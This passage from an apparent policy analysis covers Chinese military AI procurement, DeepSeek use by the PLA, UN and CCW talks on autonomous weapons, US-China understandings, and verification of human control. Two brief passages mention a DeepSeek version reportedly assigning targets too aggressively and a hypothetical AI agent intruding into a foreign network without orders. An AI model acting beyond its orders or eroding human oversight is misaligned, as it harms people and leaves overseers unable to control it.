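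### What the PLA has tried to buy

The largest public sample is the one that Probasco and colleagues assembled at CSET. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and concentrated on command, intelligence and targeting. PLA units asked for, among other things:

- software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data
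- a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles
- automatic matching of intelligence from several sources to a target's location
- AI that recognises submarines and other underwater targets from sonar data
- algorithms that measure structural damage from drone pictures
- an "intelligent deepfake system" able to swap faces in video and generate false scenes with sound.

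Most of the targeting tenders were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, which is also much of what Maven does for US forces. Jiang's objection to AI that "excessively" affects war decisions therefore also applies to projects his own side is pursuing.

The PLA may be more exposed to that danger than the Pentagon. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA values decision-support systems partly because it wants software to make up for weaknesses it sees in its officer corps. A military that doubts its officers' judgment is unlikely to encourage them to overrule the software.

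The tenders are limited as evidence. They include no classified documents and no major weapons. Most have small budgets, and deadlines are often three to six months, so many are probably experiments. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean any object that a camera detects. The tenders are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so readers can't easily check the translations. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know which projects produced anything the PLA adopted.

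An older sample of PLA purchases, from 2020, shows a different pattern. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* reports that researchers found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 records, with a particular focus on autonomous vehicles. Command systems and automated targeting software were the rarest purchases. Interest in decision support may have grown since, but the two studies selected their documents differently, so they do not prove a trend.

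### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Many Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The PLA has taken a strong interest in DeepSeek's. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 indicating DeepSeek use and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of documents over six months on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day.

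The tasks go well beyond office work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles and a cyber-operations training range with "intelligent attack" functions. In August 2025, another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison.

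Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claim that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, the system averaged less than five milliseconds per scenario, too fast for any officer to follow. The officer would see a result and have to decide whether to trust it, as American officers must with Maven.

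Patents also show an interest in using language models for intelligence. In December 2024, a state-owned defence institute applied to patent a way of training a military model on material including intercepted signals and reports from human sources, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*.

### Weapons on show

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to accompany piloted aircraft (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, *China's AI Arsenal*, 2026). More uncrewed systems are due at the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December 2026, including full-size CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones (Zhao, *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, 2026). Neither drone necessarily chooses its own targets.

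The Hongshan system, also due at Zhuhai, is more relevant to Jiang's warning. Its state-owned maker says it connects drones, ground vehicles and boats and uses AI to coordinate their missions, according to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026). The first version, shown in 2024, mainly coordinated drone swarms in flight. If the new one works as advertised, one operator could direct far more weapons than anyone could watch individually. Neither the PLA nor an independent tester has confirmed the maker's claims.

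Exhibitors have an interest in exaggerating. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) regard the show as more about strategic signalling than closing deals, though Military Times' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026) adds that China is also interested in exports. The same caution applies to US defence secretary Mark Esper's 2019 accusation that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. Such an advertisement shows that a maker was willing to sell such a weapon, which fits badly with China's stated position, but it doesn't prove that the weapon worked as advertised.

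Footage in China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows PLA soldiers training with robot dogs and small drones. This is better evidence than a tender because the equipment has reached troops. The footage doesn't show whether a machine or a soldier would decide to fire.

### Could a Chinese company refuse?

No Chinese law plainly obliges an AI company to accept an ordinary peacetime contract with the PLA, but several laws give the state ways to insist:

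- The National Defence Law, revised in 2020, requires organisations to support the building of national defence and to assist the armed forces' training, combat readiness and operations.
- Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work.
- The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets governments requisition civilian resources once the state has ordered mobilisation.

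Lawyers disagree about how far the general duties reach without a specific order. In practice, the consequences of refusing matter more. Anthropic could take its government to court, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and so do the regulators and state banks that a technology company depends on. In July, Xi told central ministries and local governments to give the military strong support, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech. A company could probably stay out of military work by not bidding. Refusing an order in public would be far more dangerous, and no Chinese AI company is publicly known to have done so on ethical grounds.

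Some Chinese companies have nevertheless set limits on paper:

| Company | Stated limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | the licence for its V3 model in December 2024 banned military use | it released its next major model, R1, a month later with no such ban |
| Unitree, a robot maker | a 2022 pledge not to arm its robots or help others to do so | state media showed armed Unitree robot dogs in PLA drills |
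| DJI, a drone maker | no marketing or sale of its drones for military use | PLA units issued tenders for DJI drones |

None of these limits kept the products away from the PLA. A unit can buy a commercial drone or robot from a dealer, whatever the manufacturer has promised. An open-weight model is even harder to withhold because people can use it without a contract and without the developer knowing. If DeepSeek refused to work for the PLA, military researchers could keep using the copies they already have. American developers of open-weight models have the same problem. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with PLA ties had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms did not allow it.

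A company may also want some distance from the military for commercial reasons, as Baidu's experience shows. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA university had tested an AI system with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie. Baidu's shares fell by more than 10%. The company denied any partnership with the university but did not say that it would refuse one.

Many smaller companies seek the work. A CSET study of contract awards from 2023 and 2024 identified 338 organisations that had won at least two AI contracts from the PLA. Sun (2026) notes in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* that almost three quarters were outside the traditional defence sector and reported no state ownership. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that state-owned companies and established research institutes still led overall. Sun argues that American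 export controls have made private companies more dependent on the Chinese state for computing power, and that military contracts let them visibly prove their loyalty.

Such contracts are not proof of capability. Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company with 266 employees, had won one of the largest PLA contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents in a bid.

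China Daily's experts took the Anthropic dispute as a warning against haste. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul concluded instead that Washington should build closer partnerships with AI companies and avoid "dramatic public spats", according to a summary by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. The PLA has little need to demand unrestricted use as the Pentagon did, because it can download the models and no Chinese company could easily fight it in court.

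### Three charges of hypocrisy

Critics who call Jiang's statement hypocritical may be making any of three claims:

1. China breaks rules that it has stated.
2. China's rules are so loose that the PLA could hardly break them.
3. Jiang had a political motive, so his warning is false.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first two conflict when critics apply them to the same rule. The table compares four Chinese positions with the PLA conduct least consistent with them. The last position comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023.

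| China's position | Conduct that fits it worst | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must always remain under human control | tenders and patents for drones that track targets and work together "with little human intervention" | not on public evidence |
| AI should not affect war decisions "excessively" | tenders for software to find and track targets and predict events | impossible to say, because China has set no threshold |
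| No country should seek absolute military advantage through AI | a plan to lead the world in AI, and PLA projects to counter American submarines and satellites | China seeks an advantage, but "absolute" is open to argument |
| Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation | the tender for a deepfake system | the closest thing to a contradiction |

The unit that wanted the deepfake system specified source material in at least ten languages, which suggests foreign audiences. The request does not show that the unit used such a system, and the PLA also issued a tender for software to detect deepfakes. But Probasco and colleagues cite reports that China already uses generative AI in disinformation campaigns aimed at Taiwan's elections. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would deny that this is interference in another country, but the rule against manipulating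 public opinion has no exception for Taiwan.

On weapons, there is much stronger evidence that China's rules are too loose than that China breaks them. Its proposed ban covers only weapons with an extreme combination of features, and "led by people" could describe almost any army. Because nothing China is likely to do would break these commitments, they give other governments little reassurance. The American standard is loose too, but the Pentagon publishes its directive and has to report to Congress. If the PLA has a similar rule, outsiders can't read it, so they can't tell whether anyone obeys it.

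The claim about motive is a mistake in reasoning. A tobacco company may have selfish reasons for warning that a rival's cigarettes cause cancer, but the warning is still true. Motive matters when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Jiang offered no secret knowledge about the Pentagon, and anyone can test his claims about accountability and human decisions against evidence from Minab or from experiments with officers. His motive matters more for predicting what China will do, because a government that warns about military AI mainly to embarrass a rival is less likely to accept limits on its own military's use of AI.

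### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials deny any contradiction. They describe China's defence policy as defensive and its military AI as led by people, and say they object to hegemony, not to armies that use AI.

The point about hegemony answers the simplest version of the charge well. Jiang never said that armies should do without AI, so the PLA's purchases of it don't contradict him. According to an earlier CSET brief, Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as the reason to speed up their own research. A country that is behind can consistently object to another's dominance while trying to catch up. But Chinese ambitions go further. Chai and Hsieh quote Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the military's science and technology commission, describing intelligentisation as a rare strategic opportunity for China to innovate and overtake.

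The defensive claim is harder to assess because the same technology can be used for defence or attack. AI that finds American submarines would help China protect its coast, but it would also help keep the US Navy away during an invasion of Taiwan. On 31 July, Defence Minister Dong Jun promised faster development of advanced combat capabilities and said the armed forces would be a "steadfast bulwark" for national reunification, according to Xinhua's *China's defense chief vows to speed up development of advanced combat capabilities* (2026). Beijing considers taking control of Taiwan an internal matter and therefore defensive. Taiwan's government disagrees, and few other countries would see an invasion as defensive.

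The claim that people lead China's military AI may well be true today. Nobody outside the PLA can confirm it.

### Propaganda or sincere concern?

Asia Society analysts compared Jiang's criticism with PLA plans for future war and called it "ultimately hypocritical." On that reading, the statement was mostly propaganda, an easy way to side with countries alarmed by the strikes on Iran. China may also have had a more strategic motive. Chai and Hsieh expected it to stay behind the United States in military AI in the short term, and the trailing country gains most from rules that slow the leader.

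There is also good evidence of real worry about military AI inside China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examined Chinese experts' own accounts of the technical obstacles to intelligentised warfare. Cheung and Lau report that some PLA researchers found one version of DeepSeek sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, while others feared that reasoning nobody can inspect would erode human oversight and complicate accountability in lethal operations. These researchers were writing for colleagues in 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, so they were probably not trying to embarrass Washington. Their fears resemble those Jiang expressed in March.

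The party has another reason to want people in charge. In his July speech, Xi called for the gun to obey the party's command forever. A weapon that acts autonomously threatens that principle, as does an officer who follows software the party doesn't control. The party's caution is sincere, but it protects the party's authority more than it protects civilians.

These motives can coexist. Engineers may fear unreliable models while diplomats use that fear to criticize a rival, and Xi can want both faster AI and firmer control. There is better evidence that the researchers are sincere than that the leadership is, whose public instructions in 2026 were about speed and combat power. A published PLA rule stating who must approve an attack, and what information they must base that decision on, would be stronger evidence of the leadership's intentions than further statements of principle.

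## China's proposal for UN-led rules and its talks with the United States

Jiang closed by proposing "multilateral AI governance with UN centrality", but he did not name a UN body or ask for a treaty. The choice of body matters because UN bodies make decisions differently, and only some can make binding rules.

| Forum | How it decides | What it can produce | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, 193 members | by vote | recommendations on arms, which bind nobody | no single state |
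| CCW, 128 member states | by consensus | a protocol that binds the states that join it | any member |
| UN Security Council, 15 members | nine votes and no veto | decisions that bind every state | China, France, Russia, the UK or the US |
| Summits outside the UN | each government signs or doesn't | voluntary declarations | no single state |

In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, asked for a "consensus-based" framework for making the rules, with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In UN disarmament talks, consensus means that one objection can stop a proposal, so the United States, Russia and China could each veto any rule they disliked.

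### Why Beijing prefers the UN

China has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, and it can usually count on the support of many developing countries in the General Assembly. It lacks these advantages at meetings convened by Washington or its allies, where the hosts write the first draft.

China also has an economic motive. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China. The initiative is mostly about civilian AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, and it supports discussing a new international AI institution under the UN. China would like the same talks to cover both access to AI and its dangers, and the UN is the most likely place for that to happen.

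China's preference for UN-led rules may still be sincere. Many small countries also want the UN to write the rules, because they fear becoming the targets of weapons whose makers wrote their own rules. But Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at a Tsinghua University event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making because they are the dominant AI powers (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, South China Morning Post).

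### Five years of Chinese proposals

China's first full statement on military AI was the position paper it gave to the CCW in December 2021. The paper covers eight areas, from strategic security and military policy to research, risk management and international cooperation. The 2023 initiative added little on military matters beyond an appeal to all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible.

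China's most detailed recent text is its April 2025 submission, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It sets out five principles in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024, which asked governments for their views. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether another government could tell if China was keeping to them.

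| Principle | What it asks of states | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence and responsibility | not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to prevent an arms race | hardly, since nobody has defined "absolute" |
| A people-centred approach | to treat humans as finally responsible and keep the relevant weapons under human control | only with records that armies keep secret |
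| "AI for Good" | to obey the law of war and try to reduce civilian casualties | partly, by investigating attacks |
| Agile governance | to assess risks, train staff and limit proliferation without hindering innovation | partly, if states publish their procedures |
| Multilateralism | to support the UN's "due role" and build frameworks on broad consensus | yes, from votes and attendance |

After setting out its principles, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggested that states test and assess military AI according to its level of risk, manage it in tiers, and write their own laws and ethical guidelines "based on their national conditions". The submission doesn't mention inspection, so every government would judge itself, which is close to what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic.

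Jiang went further than the submission in one respect, by putting the UN at the centre. The submission supports the UN's "due role" (应有作用 in the Chinese), which leaves open how large the role should be. His charge of hegemony was closer to the submission than its line on military advantage alone suggests, because in another passage China asked states to ensure that nobody uses AI to invade other countries or pursue hegemony (霸权).

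Shen's speech on 15 June 2026, three months after Jiang's answer, repeated much of it. He wanted all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control "at all times". He also called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend", so he was asking for rules on how armies use it and did not expect to keep it out of war. According to Fudan University's summary, he wanted the UN to play an "appropriate role", again a weaker phrase than Jiang's.

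In October a senior Chinese arms control official, Sun Xiaobo, made another general appeal for multilateral efforts, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

### How the two governments voted

The public voting record is the best test of China's fifth principle. The tallies below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Date | Subject | Result | United States | China |
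|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (committee) | autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | for | abstained |
| December 2024 | autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | for | abstained |
| December 2025 | autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | against | abstained |
| December 2025 | military AI in general | 167–5–5 | against | did not oppose or abstain |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | against | did not oppose |
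| October 2026 (committee) | autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | against | did not oppose |

The 2023 figures are from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), and the 2024 figures are from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The December 2025 votes are from the United Nations' summary, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Its list of states that opposed or abstained on military AI does not include China, so China almost certainly voted in favour. The October 2026 vote is from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

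Before Trump returned to office, the United States supported UN work on autonomous weapons more readily than China did. The United States then switched from voting yes to voting no. China abstained three times in a row on the resolution closest to the subject Jiang raised.

Although China wanted the UN at the centre of rule-making, it abstained in 2025 on a mild General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution, as set out in the Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), bans nothing. In it, the Assembly stresses the role of humans in the use of force and asks CCW members to finish work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also notes the UN secretary-general's call for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, which is the structure China had proposed in its 2022 working paper. China may have disliked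 the push towards negotiations, or the Assembly's growing part in work that the CCW does by consensus.

The American objection was broader. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The 2025 resolution called on states to address AI's opportunities and challenges and arranged a three-day exchange of views, where Shen later spoke. The exchange had no power to control AI, so the delegation must have been worried about where the process might lead. The United States had voted for a very similar resolution in 2024, and Klare connects the change of vote with Trump's aim of global dominance in AI.

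A government can vote against the nuclear resolution and still sincerely promise that a person will decide on a launch. The resolution demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. France and the UK also voted against it, alongside Russia and North Korea. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the official text, opens its preamble by calling nuclear disarmament and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. States that rely on nuclear deterrence often resist such language.

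### The summit declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Their declarations are voluntary and have become more specific each time:

- The Hague, February 2023: more than 60 governments, including the United States and China, back a short "call to action" on responsible use.
- Seoul, September 2024: about 60 governments back a "blueprint for action" with more detail on human control. The United States supports it and China does not.
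- A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: 35 of the 85 governments present sign a declaration with 20 principles, among them human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Neither the United States nor China signs.

Washington also launched its own Political Declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but not China.

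The A Coruña declaration contained much of what Jiang would demand five weeks later, but China had declined to sign it. China had not voted for the UN's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and at The Hague it had signed an earlier, vaguer declaration from the same series. Both facts weaken the argument Beijing could make for declining, which is that the UN should set the rules rather than a group of volunteer states. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments at A Coruña as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

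### Geneva and the word "negotiate"

The CCW is the forum with the best chance of producing a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members have discussed these weapons since May 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames the consensus rule for the lack of results. It names India, Israel, Russia and the United States, but not China, as the states that exploited the rule most.

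The CCW's expert group met from 2 to 6 March 2026, the week before Jiang spoke. The US delegation opposed the term "human control" there and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Foreign diplomats who read Jiang's English text a few days later would have seen China insist on the term the US delegation had just opposed. This may be another reason the ministry included the clause in English, though no evidence connects the two events.

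In March the group's chair circulated a working description of the weapons at issue as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A person who approves a list made by Maven does intervene, so a treaty based on this description would leave out the AI that US forces were using in Iran at the time. The General Assembly's separate discussion of military AI can cover decision-support systems, but it cannot produce binding rules.

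The group finished its work in September by agreeing on a set of elements for a possible instrument. US and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*.

The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, received two proposals for the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

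Russia slowed the conference from the start. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, and on the Monday it blocked the agenda. On the last scheduled day, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported campaigners' warnings of an "Oppenheimer moment". The fullest account of the closed sessions is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He plainly favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is precise:

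1. Early in the week, a clear majority backs negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offers "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, the text proposes a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seem to understand.
4. That night it becomes an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states consider negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objects.
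6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions have gone.

The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group can now draft a text, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

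Jurist, citing a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that 98 states support or are open to a binding instrument. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter because it would not need Russian or US consent. But it would not bind countries that stayed out, and neither the United States nor China has joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties.

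The published accounts of the November conference blame Russia and the United States for the result and don't describe China as an obstacle, but that doesn't mean China strongly supports the treaty. While two other powers object, Beijing can praise the process without having to decide how strict a treaty it would accept. If Moscow and Washington dropped their objections, China would have to vote, sign or block, and its position would become much clearer.

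### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in the summer of 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Yang reports that Geiss wanted the United States and China to take up the idea. The two governments have talked about military AI since 2023 but have put very little in writing.

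The firmest understanding between China and the United States dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers only the final decision. AI could still sort the satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way and rank the president's options. A leader could therefore keep the Lima promise and still face the situation Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao warn about, with seconds to judge a machine's assessment.

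In September 2026, the Xiangshan Forum, China's main international defence conference, brought about 2,000 officers, diplomats and academics to Beijing, including a senior Pentagon official. Pakistan's defence secretary said that technology was "compressing the strategic timeline", and several smaller Asian countries shared the concern, according to Chu (2026), in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*. Dong Jun, China's defence minister, called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI and outer space grows, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Chu found China and the United States still divided over how to control military AI, including in nuclear weapons.

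Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help if an AI agent caused a crisis by breaking into a foreign network without orders. Washington could tell Beijing within minutes that it had not intended the intrusion, but Beijing would still have to answer and decide whether to believe it. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

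Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The public accounts of that conversation do not match:

- Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.
- The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke.
- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

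Bessent's version is the most interesting of the three because it would cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, and so would address Jiang's complaint about AI's influence on war decisions. But "involved" is a low standard, since an officer who approves fifty targets in a minute is involved in all fifty decisions. The Chinese wording sounds stricter, but it is about AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. Neither government could hold the other to Bessent's point because there is no agreed text.

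The Lima statement was narrow, and both sides put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding may be much broader, but so far it consists only of one American official's description of a conversation. Even a loosely worded joint sentence on conventional weapons would be a real advance on that.

### What inspectors could check

If the two governments agreed in writing to keep every weapon under human control, each would want to know whether the other was complying, and the usual methods of arms control would not help much.

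Inspection works best on things that are hard to change quickly. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, that 10% of them have a forbidden feature built in, and that inspectors pick 30 at random. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the forbidden feature is a software setting, an army can switch all 100 drones to the permitted mode the night before a visit and switch them back a day later, whereas it couldn't rebuild them overnight. The share of drones in violation would fall from 10% to zero during the inspection, so inspectors would have no chance of finding a violation, however many drones they examined.

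| What inspectors examine | What it could show | How an army could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | whether a drone has the sensors and computing power to recognise targets by itself | most advanced drones need these parts for permitted tasks too |
| Firing circuit | whether the weapon can fire without a signal from its operator | rebuild the circuit, which takes time and may leave traces |
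| Program code | what the version on display does | load another version later |
| Digital fingerprint | whether a drone runs the version that inspectors approved | change the program between visits |
| Test flight | that the drone can wait for a person's approval | use a different mode in war |
| Logs of a real attack | whether a person approved the target, and how long they took | withhold or alter the logs |

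A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a program, and almost any change to the program changes the code. Inspectors could compare fingerprints without reading the program, which would protect military secrets. But someone would first have to examine the approved version, and few armies would show a rival how their weapons recognise targets.

The firing circuit is the most promising item in the table. If a drone physically could not fire without a coded signal from its operator, inspectors would have hardware to examine. But armies have a strong reason to refuse such a design. An enemy could disarm the whole fleet by jamming the radio link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous.

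Even a perfect inspection of the drones would reveal nothing about the software that picked their targets. The software may run on a server thousands of kilometres away, and foreign inspectors are very unlikely to get access to it or to the officers who review its target lists. Geiss's moratorium would have a similar weakness if its thresholds concerned what a model can do, because governments could cross them in a closed laboratory.

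Governments can still agree on measures that don't require inspectors. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The most practical steps would be those where each country could see if the other broke the agreement, or those that would be useful even without trust.

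Rules about where weapons go can be easy to verify. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which required their captains to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them. It needed no inspectors, because each navy could see what the other did. China and the United States have had similar rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014. They could add a minimum distance for uncrewed vessels and drones, which a captain could measure without knowing whether a person or a program was steering.

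Each government could also publish its rules on who may approve an attack. This would give investigators a standard to apply after a disaster like Minab, though it would not prove that soldiers follow the rules. The United States already publishes its rules for autonomous weapons, so this would be a larger step for China.

The Lima promise needs inspection less than most arms control promises do, although nobody could verify it either. No president or party leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval, so each has a reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. With conventional weapons, however, an army that removes humans from the decision may gain speed and resistance to jamming, and each side will suspect the other of taking that advantage.
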